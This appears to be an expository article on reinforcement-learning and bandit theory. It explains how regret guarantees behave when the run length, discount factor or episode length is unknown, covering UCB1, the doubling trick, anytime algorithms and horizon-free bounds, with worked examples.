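# Reinforcement learning guarantees that hold without knowing the effective horizon

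## What does it mean to guarantee performance without knowing the horizon?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts, observes the result, receives a number that scores it, and acts again. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robots. Theorists prove guarantees that, in any environment of a certain kind, an algorithm will lose no more than a certain amount of reward while it learns.

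A performance guarantee usually includes a horizon, a number for how far ahead results count. It may be the length of the run, the length of an episode after which everything resets, or the rate at which later rewards lose weight. Many algorithms need this number as an input, but often nobody knows what it should be. A company testing two versions of a web page does not know how many visitors will come. The designer of a robot that should work for years has no obvious reason to prefer one discount rate to another. Theorists have therefore asked when an algorithm can do without the number, and what is lost by leaving it out.

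### The environment and the policy

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions, a transition rule and a reward. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is a number that theorists usually scale to between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent sees which state it is in but has to estimate the transition rule from experience.

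For example, an agent might start in room 0 of a corridor with rooms numbered 0 to 100. On each step, it can stay put or walk one room left or right. It earns a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays in room 0, 1 for each step it stays in room 100, and 0 for anything else. The rooms are the states, and the transitions are deterministic.

A bandit is an MDP with a single state. Actions never change the state, so the agent only has to learn which action, or "arm", has the highest average reward. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the model to 1933 work on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments with unknown effects.

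A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind depends only on the current state. A learning agent needs a policy that depends on the whole history of what has happened so far, because that history contains everything the agent has learned. In this theory, a learning algorithm is a policy that maps that history to a probability for each action. One fixed policy can therefore behave very differently on its first step and on its thousandth.

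### Discounting and the effective horizon

To rank policies one has to add up rewards. The plain way is to sum them over a run of T steps. The other common way is to pick a discount factor γ below 1 and to weight the reward n steps from the start by γⁿ. The value of a policy is then

(1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over chance. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1.

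In the corridor, the best policy depends on γ. Staying in room 0 forever has value 0.5 at every γ. Walking to room 100 gives no reward for 100 steps and 1 per step after that, for a value of γ¹⁰⁰. This value is 0.37 at γ = 0.99, so the agent should stay, but 0.90 at γ = 0.999, so it should walk. Even an agent with a full map of the corridor could not choose between the two policies without knowing something about γ.

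The sum of the weights also measures how far ahead the objective reaches. An undiscounted run of N steps has total weight N, and a discounted objective has total weight 1/(1 − γ), so the two are comparable when N = 1/(1 − γ). That gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this quantity by its common name, the effective horizon, and notes that it is proportional to the number of steps after which a reward loses half its value.

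The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a rule of thumb rather than a cut-off. The first N steps carry a share 1 − γᴺ of the total discount weight. When N = 1/(1 − γ), this share is close to 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, so more than a third of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon.

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Share of weight inside it | Steps until a reward's weight halves | Steps holding over 95% of the weight | Steps holding over 99% |
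|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 65.1% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63.4% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63.2% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Some definitions of the effective horizon include nearly all of the discount weight. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the smallest number of steps after which the remaining share of the weight is below a chosen ε. The last two columns of the table use this definition, with ε at 0.05 and 0.01. The lecture notes RL Theory use ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ), which applies the limit ε to the discounted reward still to come without first multiplying it by (1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 921 steps, roughly nine times 1/(1 − γ). Two papers with the same γ can therefore report very different effective horizons, though for a fixed ε all these versions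 grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), up to a logarithmic factor.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" for a measure of how hard an environment is, unrelated to discounting. It is roughly the number of steps of exhaustive lookahead an agent needs to find the best action if it evaluates everything beyond those steps by playing at random.

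The discount factor γ can be interpreted as the probability that a run continues after each step. If a run ends after each step with probability 1 per cent, then step n takes place with probability 0.99ⁿ, the run lasts 100 steps on average, and its expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum at γ = 0.99. Mandal and Radanović (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, prove more generally that every probability distribution over lengths corresponds to its own discount function. An agent that knows the probability distribution of its stopping time therefore already has a discount, so "not knowing the horizon" below means not knowing that distribution either.

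### Regret, and what counts as learning

Regret is the reward an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. For T steps of a bandit whose best arm pays μ* on average, it is

R(T) = T·μ* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

With discounting, regret is the best possible value minus the agent's value at the same γ. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) includes the factor (1 − γ) in both values, so the resulting normalised regret is between 0 and 1.

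Suppose a bandit has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other with probability 0.5, and the agent does not know which is which. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.1 on average compared with the better one. An agent that picks at random forever loses 0.05 per step, or 50,000 over a million steps. An agent that tries each arm 100 times and then sticks to the one with the better record loses far less, but in about 8 per cent of cases it settles on the worse arm for good. Its expected loss is still almost 0.008 per step, or about 7,700 over a million steps. Its regret is therefore linear in the number of steps T, and a longer run does not bring the average loss below that level.

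Sublinear regret means that R(T)/T goes to zero, which rules out both agents. If regret grows like √T, the agent loses an average of 0.001 per step over its first million steps and 0.0001 per step over its first hundred million. Its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the better arm from the start, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by learning. Leike and colleagues count a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee for it, and Kosoy uses the same criterion to make "the agent learns the environment" precise. The guarantee has to cover a whole class because a policy that always pulls the left arm has zero regret wherever that arm is better, even though it has learned nothing.

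The discounted counterpart is that normalised regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. If unnormalised discounted regret grows like the square root of the effective horizon, it is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.9999. Multiplying by (1 − γ) turns these into 0.1 and 0.01.

### Four quantities that share a name

Papers write "horizon" for at least four different things, and ignorance of each is a different predicament.

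The run length T is the number of steps over which the agent acts and is judged. Besson and Kaufmann observe that the organisers of a clinical study often fix the number of patients in advance, whereas nobody can say how many people will visit a website in a given period. They call an algorithm "anytime" if it does not need to know T. Such an algorithm cannot choose its actions based on T, so it must play its first thousand steps the same way whether the run stops there or goes on to a million. As the run continues, each further step shows that T is at least that large. The doubling trick uses this information to restart an algorithm with ever longer assumed run lengths.

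The effective horizon is set by the discount factor γ, which is part of what the designers want and can't be inferred from the states or rewards the agent observes. The agent can only go by the current time step. By step 10,000, an objective with an effective horizon of 100 has placed practically all its weight on past steps, so only objectives with much longer horizons still give future rewards significant weight. Only weights of the form γⁿ give a constant effective horizon. If the weight of step t falls as 1/t² instead, about half of the remaining weight at any moment lies within the next t steps, so the effective horizon is about a thousand steps at step 1,000 and a million at step 1,000,000. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that eventually optimal behaviour implies sublinear regret, under conditions that exclude discounts of this sort. When the horizon grows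 in proportion to time, a policy might repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its current horizon exploring, and the resulting loss would never become negligible.

Episode length, H, applies to tasks that reset. The agent plays K episodes of H steps, as in repeated games of Go, and its regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best expected reward for that episode and the expected reward of the policy it used. Because the task resets, a bad episode does not put the agent in a worse position for the next one. Mandal and Radanović note that existing algorithms assume the length is fixed and known in advance. In their setting the length is random, and when its distribution is unknown, the agent estimates it from the episodes it has seen. This requires many completed episodes, so an agent that learns in one long run without resets cannot do it.

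Finally, the environment has a time scale of its own, independent of the objective. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) uses two measures of it. The diameter is the expected number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. The bias span is the difference in total reward between starting an optimal policy in the best state and starting it in the worst. Both are 100 in the corridor, because the longest walk takes 100 steps and an agent that starts in room 0 instead of room 100 forgoes 100 units of reward on the way. An agent that doesn't know this scale cannot tell, after sixty empty rooms, whether the next forty are worth walking through, even if it knows T and γ. Some algorithms require the bias span as an input, and those that don't are called "prior-free".

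### A bound without the horizon, an algorithm without the horizon

A result can be described as free of the horizon either because its regret bound does not grow with the horizon or because its algorithm does not need the horizon as an input. Neither property implies the other, as two results from the summer of 2026 show, one for each direction.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a regret bound of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms of S, A, K and the permitted failure probability. The episode length H does not appear in the bound, even in a logarithm. They cap the total reward of an episode at 1, since otherwise longer episodes would offer more reward to lose. Yet their algorithm takes both H and K as inputs. It plans for most of the episode and reserves a final stretch for exploration. The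 length of that stretch is a fraction of H that depends on S, A and K, so someone who did not know the episode length could not run the algorithm as written.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) gives the second kind of result, in a setting with several players and hidden information. Its algorithm works in stages of geometrically growing length and reuses all earlier data at every stage, so it never needs the number of episodes T, and one theorem covers every T. The bound still grows with both H and T, roughly as H√T times factors for the complexity of the game. A guarantee that covers every T is the useful kind for the website, where the number of visitors is unknown.

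### One policy, or one for each horizon

The phrase "for every horizon there is a guarantee" also has two readings, and a two-armed bandit shows the difference. Suppose the agent tries each arm T^(2/3) times in a run of T steps, then commits to the arm with the better record. In a run of 1,000 steps, it tries each arm 100 times and has an expected regret of about 16. In a run of a million steps, it tries each arm 10,000 times and has an expected regret of about 1,000, nearly all of it from the trials. Regret per step falls from 0.016 to 0.001 and keeps falling as T grows, so the agent learns by the standard above.

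But no single agent did this. The recipe describes a family of policies, called a metapolicy, with one policy for each T, and someone has to choose which one to use. Choosing the wrong one causes substantial losses. The policy meant for 1,000 steps loses about 7,700 if the run continues to a million, and the policy meant for a million steps, if it alternates the arms during its trials, loses 50 if the run stops at 1,000. Each policy on its own has linear regret, because it eventually stops trying both arms and has some chance of having settled on the wrong one.

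A metapolicy guarantee holds if, for every γ (or T), some policy meets the bound, and that policy may depend on γ (or T). An anytime guarantee requires a single policy that meets the bound for every γ (or T). An anytime guarantee therefore implies a metapolicy guarantee, since the same policy can be used for every value. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* offers a metapolicy guarantee. Kosoy writes that its algorithm "is not anytime", because its parameters depend on the target discount.

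How much the difference between a metapolicy and an anytime policy matters depends on when the user learns γ or T. If the user learns it before the agent starts, a metapolicy is as good as an anytime policy and often uses fewer resources. If the user learns it only after the run, a metapolicy doesn't help, because nobody could have picked the right member. In some environments with irreversible mistakes, some metapolicy has vanishing regret but no single policy does. In a two-armed bandit, no mistake is permanent, so a single policy can have sublinear regret. To do so, it must keep exploring both arms forever, but less and less often.

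## How do bandit algorithms cope with a run of unknown length?

The algorithm in the last example is called explore-then-commit. It tries each arm m times, then plays the better one for the rest of the run. The choice of m depends on the run length T.

Suppose the average rewards of two arms differ by Δ. The trials cost mΔ in expectation. After them, the agent may commit to the worse arm, and then it loses Δ on every remaining step. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−mΔ²) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hence

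R(T) ≤ mΔ + TΔ·exp(−mΔ²)

The right-hand side is smallest at m = ln(TΔ²)/Δ². For Δ = 0.1, that means 230 trials of each arm in a run of 1,000 steps and 921 in a run of a million. If the arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent that tries each arm 921 times loses about 92 in reward over a million steps. An agent that tries each arm 230 times loses about 1,500, because it has a 1.5 per cent chance of playing the worse arm for almost the whole run.

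This choice of m also requires Δ, which the agent doesn't know. To get a regret bound that holds for every Δ, the agent has to balance m, the most regret the trials can add, against the other term's largest value, about 0.43·T/√m. The two balance when m is proportional to T^(2/3), the rule used in the example above, and the regret bound is of the same order. Both choices of m depend on T because any chance of error that remains when the agent commits is multiplied by the length of the rest of the run.

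Other algorithms are sensitive to T. *Regret Minimization via Saddle Point Optimization* (2024) tested an algorithm called E2D, which chose among ten actions for 2,000 steps, with a parameter tuned for 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Over 100 runs, a version that adjusts the parameter as it goes did better than each of the three versions tuned for too short a run.

### UCB1 and its growing confidence widths

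An agent can avoid the problem by never committing. The best-known algorithm of this kind is UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". It plays each arm once, and from then on it plays the arm with the largest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the current step and n is the number of times the agent has played that arm. The square root is a confidence width, a margin for how far the true average might lie above the observed one. An arm can therefore come out on top because it has paid well or because the agent has seldom tried it. Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies*, set UCB1 beside a version for known run lengths, which differs only in having ln T where UCB1 has ln t.

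With ln t in the formula, an arm's width grows while the agent isn't playing it, so the agent must eventually try it again, as *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) points out. But the logarithm grows so slowly that these retries become rare. With two arms whose mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and ignoring random fluctuations, UCB1 plays the worse arm about 250 times in the first thousand steps, 2,500 times in the first million and 3,600 times in the first hundred million. Its regret at those points is about 25, 250 and 360. Explore-then-commit did better at a million steps, but only because it was given both T and the gap.

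UCB1's expected regret is provably at most 12·ln T times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, for every T from 3 upwards, provided the arms' averages don't change. If an arm can suddenly improve, UCB1 may retry it too late. *Fooling Algorithms* constructs a change after which UCB1 never returns to the improved arm within the run, so its regret is linear in T. The version with ln T fails in the same way.

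A bound containing 1/Δ is uninformative when two arms are almost equal, so theorists also bound the worst regret over all bandits at a given T. For K arms, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT). UCB1 guarantees regret of order √(KT log T), according to *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025). An algorithm may therefore have a logarithmic guarantee for each fixed bandit and a square-root guarantee for the worst case, and a method that removes the need to know T may preserve one but weaken the other.

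### Shrinking learning rates

UCB1 relies on each arm having a fixed average reward, while adversarial algorithms allow an opponent to choose the rewards. Their usual starting point is the experts problem, in which the agent sees after each step the reward that every option, or "expert", would have given. Regret then compares the agent's total reward with that of the single expert that did best over the whole run.

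The classical algorithm, multiplicative weights, follows expert i with a probability proportional to exp(η·Gᵢ), where Gᵢ is the expert's total gain so far and η is the learning rate. With a small η, the agent is slow to favour the leader. With a large one, it overreacts to luck. Harvey, Liaw and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice*, analyse a continuous-time version for n experts, with gains scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For a constant learning rate,

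regret ≤ ln n/η + ηT/2

The best constant is η = √(2 ln n/T), which gives a regret of at most √(2T ln n). Setting η this way requires knowing the run length T in advance.

When T is unknown, the algorithm uses the rate √(ln n/t) at step t. The term ηT/2 then becomes half the sum of these rates. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T, this term is at most √(T ln n). The term ln n/η, which now grows as the rate falls, also reaches √(T ln n). The total, 2√(T ln n), holds at every T and is √2 times the bound for known T. With ten experts and 10,000 steps, the bound is 303 when T is unknown and 215 when it is known. The discrete algorithm has the same bounds.

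In an adversarial bandit, the agent sees only the reward of the arm it played and has to estimate the others, but the same change works. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses a constant rate when T is known and a rate proportional to 1/√t when it isn't, with the same bound on the sum in both cases.

### The doubling trick

Both of these methods change the algorithm itself, and each requires a new proof. The doubling trick, which Besson and Kaufmann trace to a 1995 paper on adversarial bandits, uses any base algorithm that needs a run length, without modifying it, as follows.

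1. Assume a run length L, say 1.
2. Start the base algorithm from scratch, tuned for L steps, and let it play L steps.
3. If the run is still going, double L and return to step 2.

Suppose the base algorithm has regret at most c√L in a run of L steps, and the run ends during the phase of length 2ᵐ. The earlier phases took 1 + 2 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1 steps, so T is at least 2ᵐ. In a bandit with fixed averages, no step has a negative expected loss, so counting the last phase in full can only overstate the regret. Adding up the phases gives a geometric series with ratio √2:

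R(T) ≤ c·(1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2ᵐ)) < c·√(2ᵐ)·√2/(√2 − 1) ≤ 3.41·c√T

The series grows so fast that its last term makes up almost a third of the total, however many restarts came before. For a base algorithm with a T^(2/3) bound, such as explore-then-commit, the same sum gives a factor of about 2.7. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) removes T from its algorithm this way, with assumed lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

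The growth factor need not be 2. Besson and Kaufmann let the restart times grow by a factor b and find that the constant for square-root bounds is √(b(b − 1))/(√b − 1). A small b causes many restarts, while a large b means that the last phase may be tuned for far more steps than remain. The constant is smallest at b = (3 + √5)/2, about 2.62, where it is 3.33. Doubling gives 3.41, so there is little reason to change the factor. Part of the increase in regret comes from restarting itself, not from a loose proof. If the base algorithm's regret is at least c√T, their lower bound for the doubled version is about 1.71·c√T, apart from smaller terms.

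### A run in nine phases

This example again uses the arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The base algorithm is explore-then-commit, which tries each arm L^(2/3) times, where L is the assumed length. L starts at 200, and the agent restarts at steps 200, 400, 800 and so on. The run stops at step 45,678.

| Steps | Assumed length | Trials of each arm | Chance of committing to the worse arm | Expected loss |
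|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 200 | 34 | 20% | 6 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 34 | 20% | 6 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 54 | 15% | 10 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 86 | 9% | 14 |
| 1,601–3,200 | 1,600 | 137 | 5% | 20 |
| 3,201–6,400 | 3,200 | 217 | 1.8% | 27 |
| 6,401–12,800 | 6,400 | 345 | 0.4% | 37 |
| 12,801–25,600 | 12,800 | 547 | 0.04% | 55 |
| 25,601–45,678 | 25,600 | 869 | 0.001% | 87 |

The expected regret is about 262. An agent that knew T from the start would try each arm 1,278 times and have an expected regret of about 128, so not knowing T roughly doubles the regret. An agent that stuck with its choice from the first phase would have an expected regret of about 930.

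Restarting is harmless here because the reward lost in a bad phase is at most the number of steps in that phase. If the agent commits to the wrong arm in the first phase, it loses 0.1 on each of the remaining 132 steps, about 13 in all. At step 201, it faces the same two arms with the same rewards. The proof above adds up the losses from the phases as if each phase were a separate run, so it fails in environments where an early mistake can permanently reduce the reward available in later phases.

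Restarting wastes information. At step 25,601, the agent discards 25,600 observations and starts again by trying an arm it had good reason to reject. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, call this "clearly wasteful and probably not very practical". Besson and Kaufmann tried a variant that gives each new copy of the base algorithm all earlier observations. It did better in their simulations, but they could not prove a bound for it, and the variant does not suit algorithms that eliminate arms or commit to one.

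An algorithm can keep its data from earlier stages and still have a proven guarantee. The algorithm in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* reuses all earlier data at every stage and allots stage e a failure probability of at most δ/(2e²). These probabilities sum to less than δ over infinitely many stages, so the guarantee holds however long the run lasts.

The first assumed length also matters. *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (2026) studies arms that pay more the more often the agent plays them. Suppose there are 100 arms, the run lasts 10 steps, and only one arm pays anything, giving 1 on its first play, 2 on its second, and so on. The obvious doubling schedule has a first phase of 20 steps, which begins by trying 10 random arms once each. The run ends before the agent can commit to an arm, so the agent collects 0.1 on average, whereas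 playing the good arm throughout would earn 55. The paper uses a different schedule to get a guarantee at every run length.

### Restarts and logarithmic regret

Doubling weakens the logarithmic guarantee. In the square-root case the last phase dominated the sum, but a logarithm barely grows from one phase to the next, so each phase adds only slightly more regret than the one before. With about log T phases, each with regret of order log T, the total is of order (log T)². Besson and Kaufmann prove that if the base algorithm's regret is at least of order log T, then geometric restarts with any growth factor have regret at least of order (log T)².

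Restarting much less often fixes this. If the restart times are 200, 200² = 40,000 and 200⁴ = 1.6 billion, the logarithm of the phase length roughly doubles each time. The sum of the phases' regrets is then geometric again, and the logarithmic bound still holds with an extra factor of 4. For a base algorithm whose regret in a phase of length L is ln L, the nine phases in the table would give a total regret of 67, compared with 10.7 for a single run of known length. This exponential schedule would give at most 37, counting its last phase in full.

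These long phases weaken the square-root guarantee. When each restart time is the previous one raised to a power b, a base bound of √T becomes one of order T^(b/2). This is T^0.55 at b = 1.1, but at b = 2 it is T, which guarantees nothing. Besson and Kaufmann's lower bound for this case is only T^(1/(2b)), and they suspect that a tighter analysis would improve the upper bound for exponential restarts.

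Any improvement on the T^(b/2) bound must come from properties of particular base algorithms. Suppose the base algorithm plays at random for its first √L steps and then behaves optimally. Its regret in a complete run of L steps is of order √L. But under the schedule with b = 2, at step 40,001 it begins a phase tuned for 1.6 billion steps, so it plays at random for the next 40,000. If the run stops at step 80,000, at least half of its steps were random, and the same happens after every later restart.

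Besson and Kaufmann also compared the schedules in simulations with nine arms, averaged over 1,000 runs. Each run lasted 45,678 steps, a length chosen so that no schedule would restart right at the end. All schedules began with an assumed length of 200. For arms that pay 0 or 1, the base algorithm was kl-UCB++, a refined variant of UCB1 that requires T. Doubling and exponential restarts with b = 1.1 both performed poorly because their many short early phases increased regret. A schedule with restarts at 200 and 40,000 did about as well as kl-UCB++ with the true T until step 40,000, when the second restart caused a visible jump in regret. The results were similar for arms with normally distributed rewards. The choice of best schedule evidently depends on where the run ends.

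### Anytime algorithms with the best known rates

A single doubling schedule can't preserve the best logarithmic and square-root guarantees together, but an algorithm built to be anytime can have both. The story begins with MOSS ("minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case"), which eliminates the extra √(log T) in UCB1's worst-case bound. It plays the arm with the largest value of

average reward so far + √(ln₊(T/(Kn)) / (2n))

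where ln₊ is the logarithm, or zero if the logarithm is negative. Once the agent has played an arm T/K times, its fair share of the run, the width of that arm is zero and the agent takes its average at face value.

Degenne and Perchet (2016), in *Anytime optimal algorithms in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, introduced MOSS-anytime, an anytime version of MOSS. Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues (2018), in *KL-UCB-switch*, analysed a form that replaces T with the current step t, so an arm's width can become positive again as the run goes on. They proved regret bounds of 17√(KT) for MOSS and 30√(KT) for MOSS-anytime, plus K − 1 in each case for trying every arm once. The doubling trick would raise the 17 to about 58, so changing the formula gives the better bound. The true regrets of MOSS and MOSS-anytime may be closer together than these upper bounds.

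Besson and Kaufmann left open whether any anytime algorithm could match both the √(KT) rate and the best possible constant in front of log T. Garivier and colleagues show that one can. Their algorithm gives a seldom-played arm a sharper confidence width, calculated from the whole distribution of its rewards, and switches to the MOSS width once the arm has been played about (t/K)^(1/5) times. The worst-case bound is 44√(KT), compared with 23√(KT) for the version that requires T, and both versions have the optimal constant in front of log T. Garivier and colleagues explain that restarts could not have achieved this because the two rates need different phase lengths and any restarting multiplies the constant in front of log T.

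### Does not knowing T have an unavoidable price?

In the results so far, not knowing T has worsened the constants but not the growth rates. With two experts, even the best algorithm has a worse constant when T is unknown.

With two experts and losses between 0 and 1, the best possible regret for a known T is about √(T/2π), or 0.399√T, as Thomas Cover proved in 1967. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives a fast algorithm that comes within 1.3 of this. For unknown T, Harvey and colleagues published an algorithm in 2020 that keeps regret below about 0.653√t at every step t, and they proved that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant. That constant is about 64 per cent larger than the one for known T. Over 10,000 steps, the two algorithms guarantee regret of at most about 41 and 65, respectively.

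A random opponent accounts for both numbers. At each step, it flips a fair coin to decide which expert gets a loss of 1 and which gets 0. Whatever the agent does, its total loss after t steps averages t/2. If the experts' total losses differ by D, the better expert's total is (t − D)/2, so the agent's expected regret is half the average of D. D is the distance of a random walk from its starting point. At a fixed time T it averages about √(2T/π), and half of that is Cover's value.

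When the agent does not know T, the opponent may also choose when to stop, and it can wait until D is large compared with √t. A theorem about random walks, which Harvey and colleagues prove in a new way, limits this advantage. For every stopping rule, the average of D at the stopping time is at most 1.307 times the average of √t at that time, and 1.307 is the smallest constant for which this holds. The corresponding level of regret is half as large, 0.653√t. Ignoring the regret of an initial warm-up period would not help the agent, because the opponent can force regret close to this level again later.

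The best proved bounds for known and unknown T differ by the factor of √2 found above, but nobody has shown that this gap is necessary. Harvey and colleagues conjecture that it vanishes when the number of experts, n, is large. In support, they constructed an anytime algorithm in 2022 that matches the known-T constant for large n when the experts' gains are independent random walks in continuous time. Many of the known lower bounds use independent experts, so proving that the gap persists for large n would take a more sophisticated adversary.

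If the length is random and neither side knows when the run will end, the uncertainty limits the opponent as well as the learner. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026) considers runs that stop with a fixed small probability after each step, like the discounted objectives described earlier. The opponent must use one strategy for every length, so it can't do better than an opponent that optimises for each length separately. Averaging the known-T bound over the random length then multiplies the earlier bound for this problem by √π/2, lowering it by about 11 per cent.

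### Rare bad runs

Expected regret is an average over runs, so two algorithms with the same expected regret can differ greatly in how often they fail badly. Knowing T affects how often this happens, even in an ordinary bandit. The version of UCB1 that uses ln T keeps its regret within a constant multiple of log T with probability at least 1 − C/T, for some constant C. Salomon and Audibert prove that no anytime policy can guarantee this for all bandits with rewards between 0 and 1.

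Suppose one arm always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and otherwise pays nothing. If the probability is 1/4, an agent with a good guarantee at every step N can try the uncertain arm only about log N times in its first N steps. Now suppose the probability is 3/4, but the first few tries all pay nothing. The agent then acts as it would if the probability were 1/4, and keeps playing the arm that pays 0.5.

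Once N reaches a large enough multiple of log T, the agent has lost more than the guarantee for T allows. This takes only about log log T unlucky tries, and the chance of that many failures in a row is a power of 1/log T, which is much larger than 1/T. An agent that knew T could protect itself by trying the uncertain arm about log T times at the start, which a guarantee for T alone permits. An anytime agent can't do this, because it would break the guarantee for short runs.

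The chance that UCB1's regret exceeds the logarithmic level after T steps is at most of order 1/(log T)³. Ignoring constants, that bound is about 1 in 2,600 at a million steps, instead of 1 in a million.

Knowing the run length T still helps when algorithms accept a higher average regret to make very large regret less likely. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) shows this for policies whose expected regret on each fixed bandit is about √T. The lowest achievable probability of a regret above x falls roughly as exp(−√T) if T is known, and as exp(−√x) if it is not. For a million steps and x = 10,000, the exponents are about −1,000 and −100, up to constants and logarithms, so both probabilities are negligible. The paper finds no such gap for the worst case over all bandits.

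### When the best choice depends on T

Not knowing T does only modest harm in these cases because the best arm in an ordinary bandit is the same at every T. The agent has to find that arm, but it never has to choose between doing well in a short run and doing well in a long one. If the arms change as the agent plays them, it may have to make that choice.

*Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) gives a short proof with two arms. One always gives a reward of 1. The other gives L on its first play, 2L on its second and so on, where L is a small number. The best choice is to play the steady arm throughout a run of 1/L steps, for a total reward of 1/L, but the rising arm throughout a run of 3/L steps, for a total of about 4.5/L.

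If, after 1/L steps, an agent has played the steady arm less than half the time, it has collected at most about 0.625/L, and its regret is at least 0.375/L if the run stops there. If it has played the steady arm at least half the time by then, the run can continue to 3/L steps. Even if the agent plays only the rising arm from then on, it collects at most about 3.625/L in total, so its regret is at least about 0.875/L. Both regrets are proportional to the length of the run. This argument covers every algorithm that doesn't know T, so neither restarts nor growing confidence widths can help.

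Not knowing T can by itself keep an agent's regret from tending to zero. *Nonpreemptive Scheduling While Learning Context-Dependent Service Rates* (2026) studies a server that has to finish each job it starts. In one of its examples, the server is free and two kinds of job are waiting. The only optimal choice is to start job B if the run ends after a certain number of steps, but job A if it ends 13 steps later. Situations like this keep recurring, and each wrong choice causes a fixed loss, so no anytime policy has regret that tends to zero, even if it knows every service rate and the distribution of incoming jobs.

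## Can a regret bound be independent of the length of an episode?

In a task that resets, the agent plays K episodes of H steps each, and longer episodes need not take more attempts to learn. If the environment follows the same rules at every step and the total reward in an episode is at most 1, some algorithms have regret bounds that do not depend on H at all. The best of these bounds, from 2026, also grows as slowly with K as possible, up to logarithmic factors. But it only becomes informative after billions of episodes, even in a tiny environment.

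### Comparing short and long episodes

If each step could give a reward of up to 1, longer episodes would offer more reward to lose. Many papers avoided this by limiting the reward of each step to 1/H. Jiang and Agarwal, in *Open Problem* (2018), suspected that technical assumptions like this hid the difficulty of long horizons. The 1/H limit excludes tasks in which all the reward comes from a single event, such as reaching a goal. The results below only require that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode, whatever the agent does.

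The cap still restricts rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly. If an agent can take the same action in the same state twice in one episode, it may be able to keep repeating it in a loop of at most S steps. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) proves that such an action can give a reward of at most 2S/H each time, so the agent can collect any larger reward from a given state and action at most once per episode.

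With the cap, regret over K episodes lies between 0 and K, and a bound above K is uninformative.

Counting episodes instead of steps also matters, because a longer episode supplies more data. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of the H steps in an episode. Each press of the first button gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/H, each press of the second gives the same reward with probability 1/(2H), and an episode gives at most one reward. An agent that presses only the first button is rewarded in about 63 per cent of episodes, compared with 39 per cent for the second. The number of presses needed to tell the buttons apart is proportional to H, but each episode provides H presses, so it takes a few dozen episodes whether H is 100 or a million.

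The rules must also stay the same from step to step. Suppose the agent must choose between two levers at a random step in each episode, and which lever is better depends on the step. The agent then faces H separate bandits and meets each in about K/H episodes. Its regret on each is of order √(K/H), which adds up to H·√(K/H) = √(HK). With a million episodes of a million steps, it meets each bandit about once and learns almost nothing. If the same lever were better at every step, the agent's regret would be of order √K, or about 1,000. As Zhou and colleagues explain, transitions that vary with the step multiply the number of unknowns by H, so a factor of √H is unavoidable in general.

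### A conjecture and its refutation

The benchmark is the contextual bandit, where each episode has one step. The agent sees a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action does not affect the next state. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(SAK) for this problem, so the same limit applies to longer episodes.

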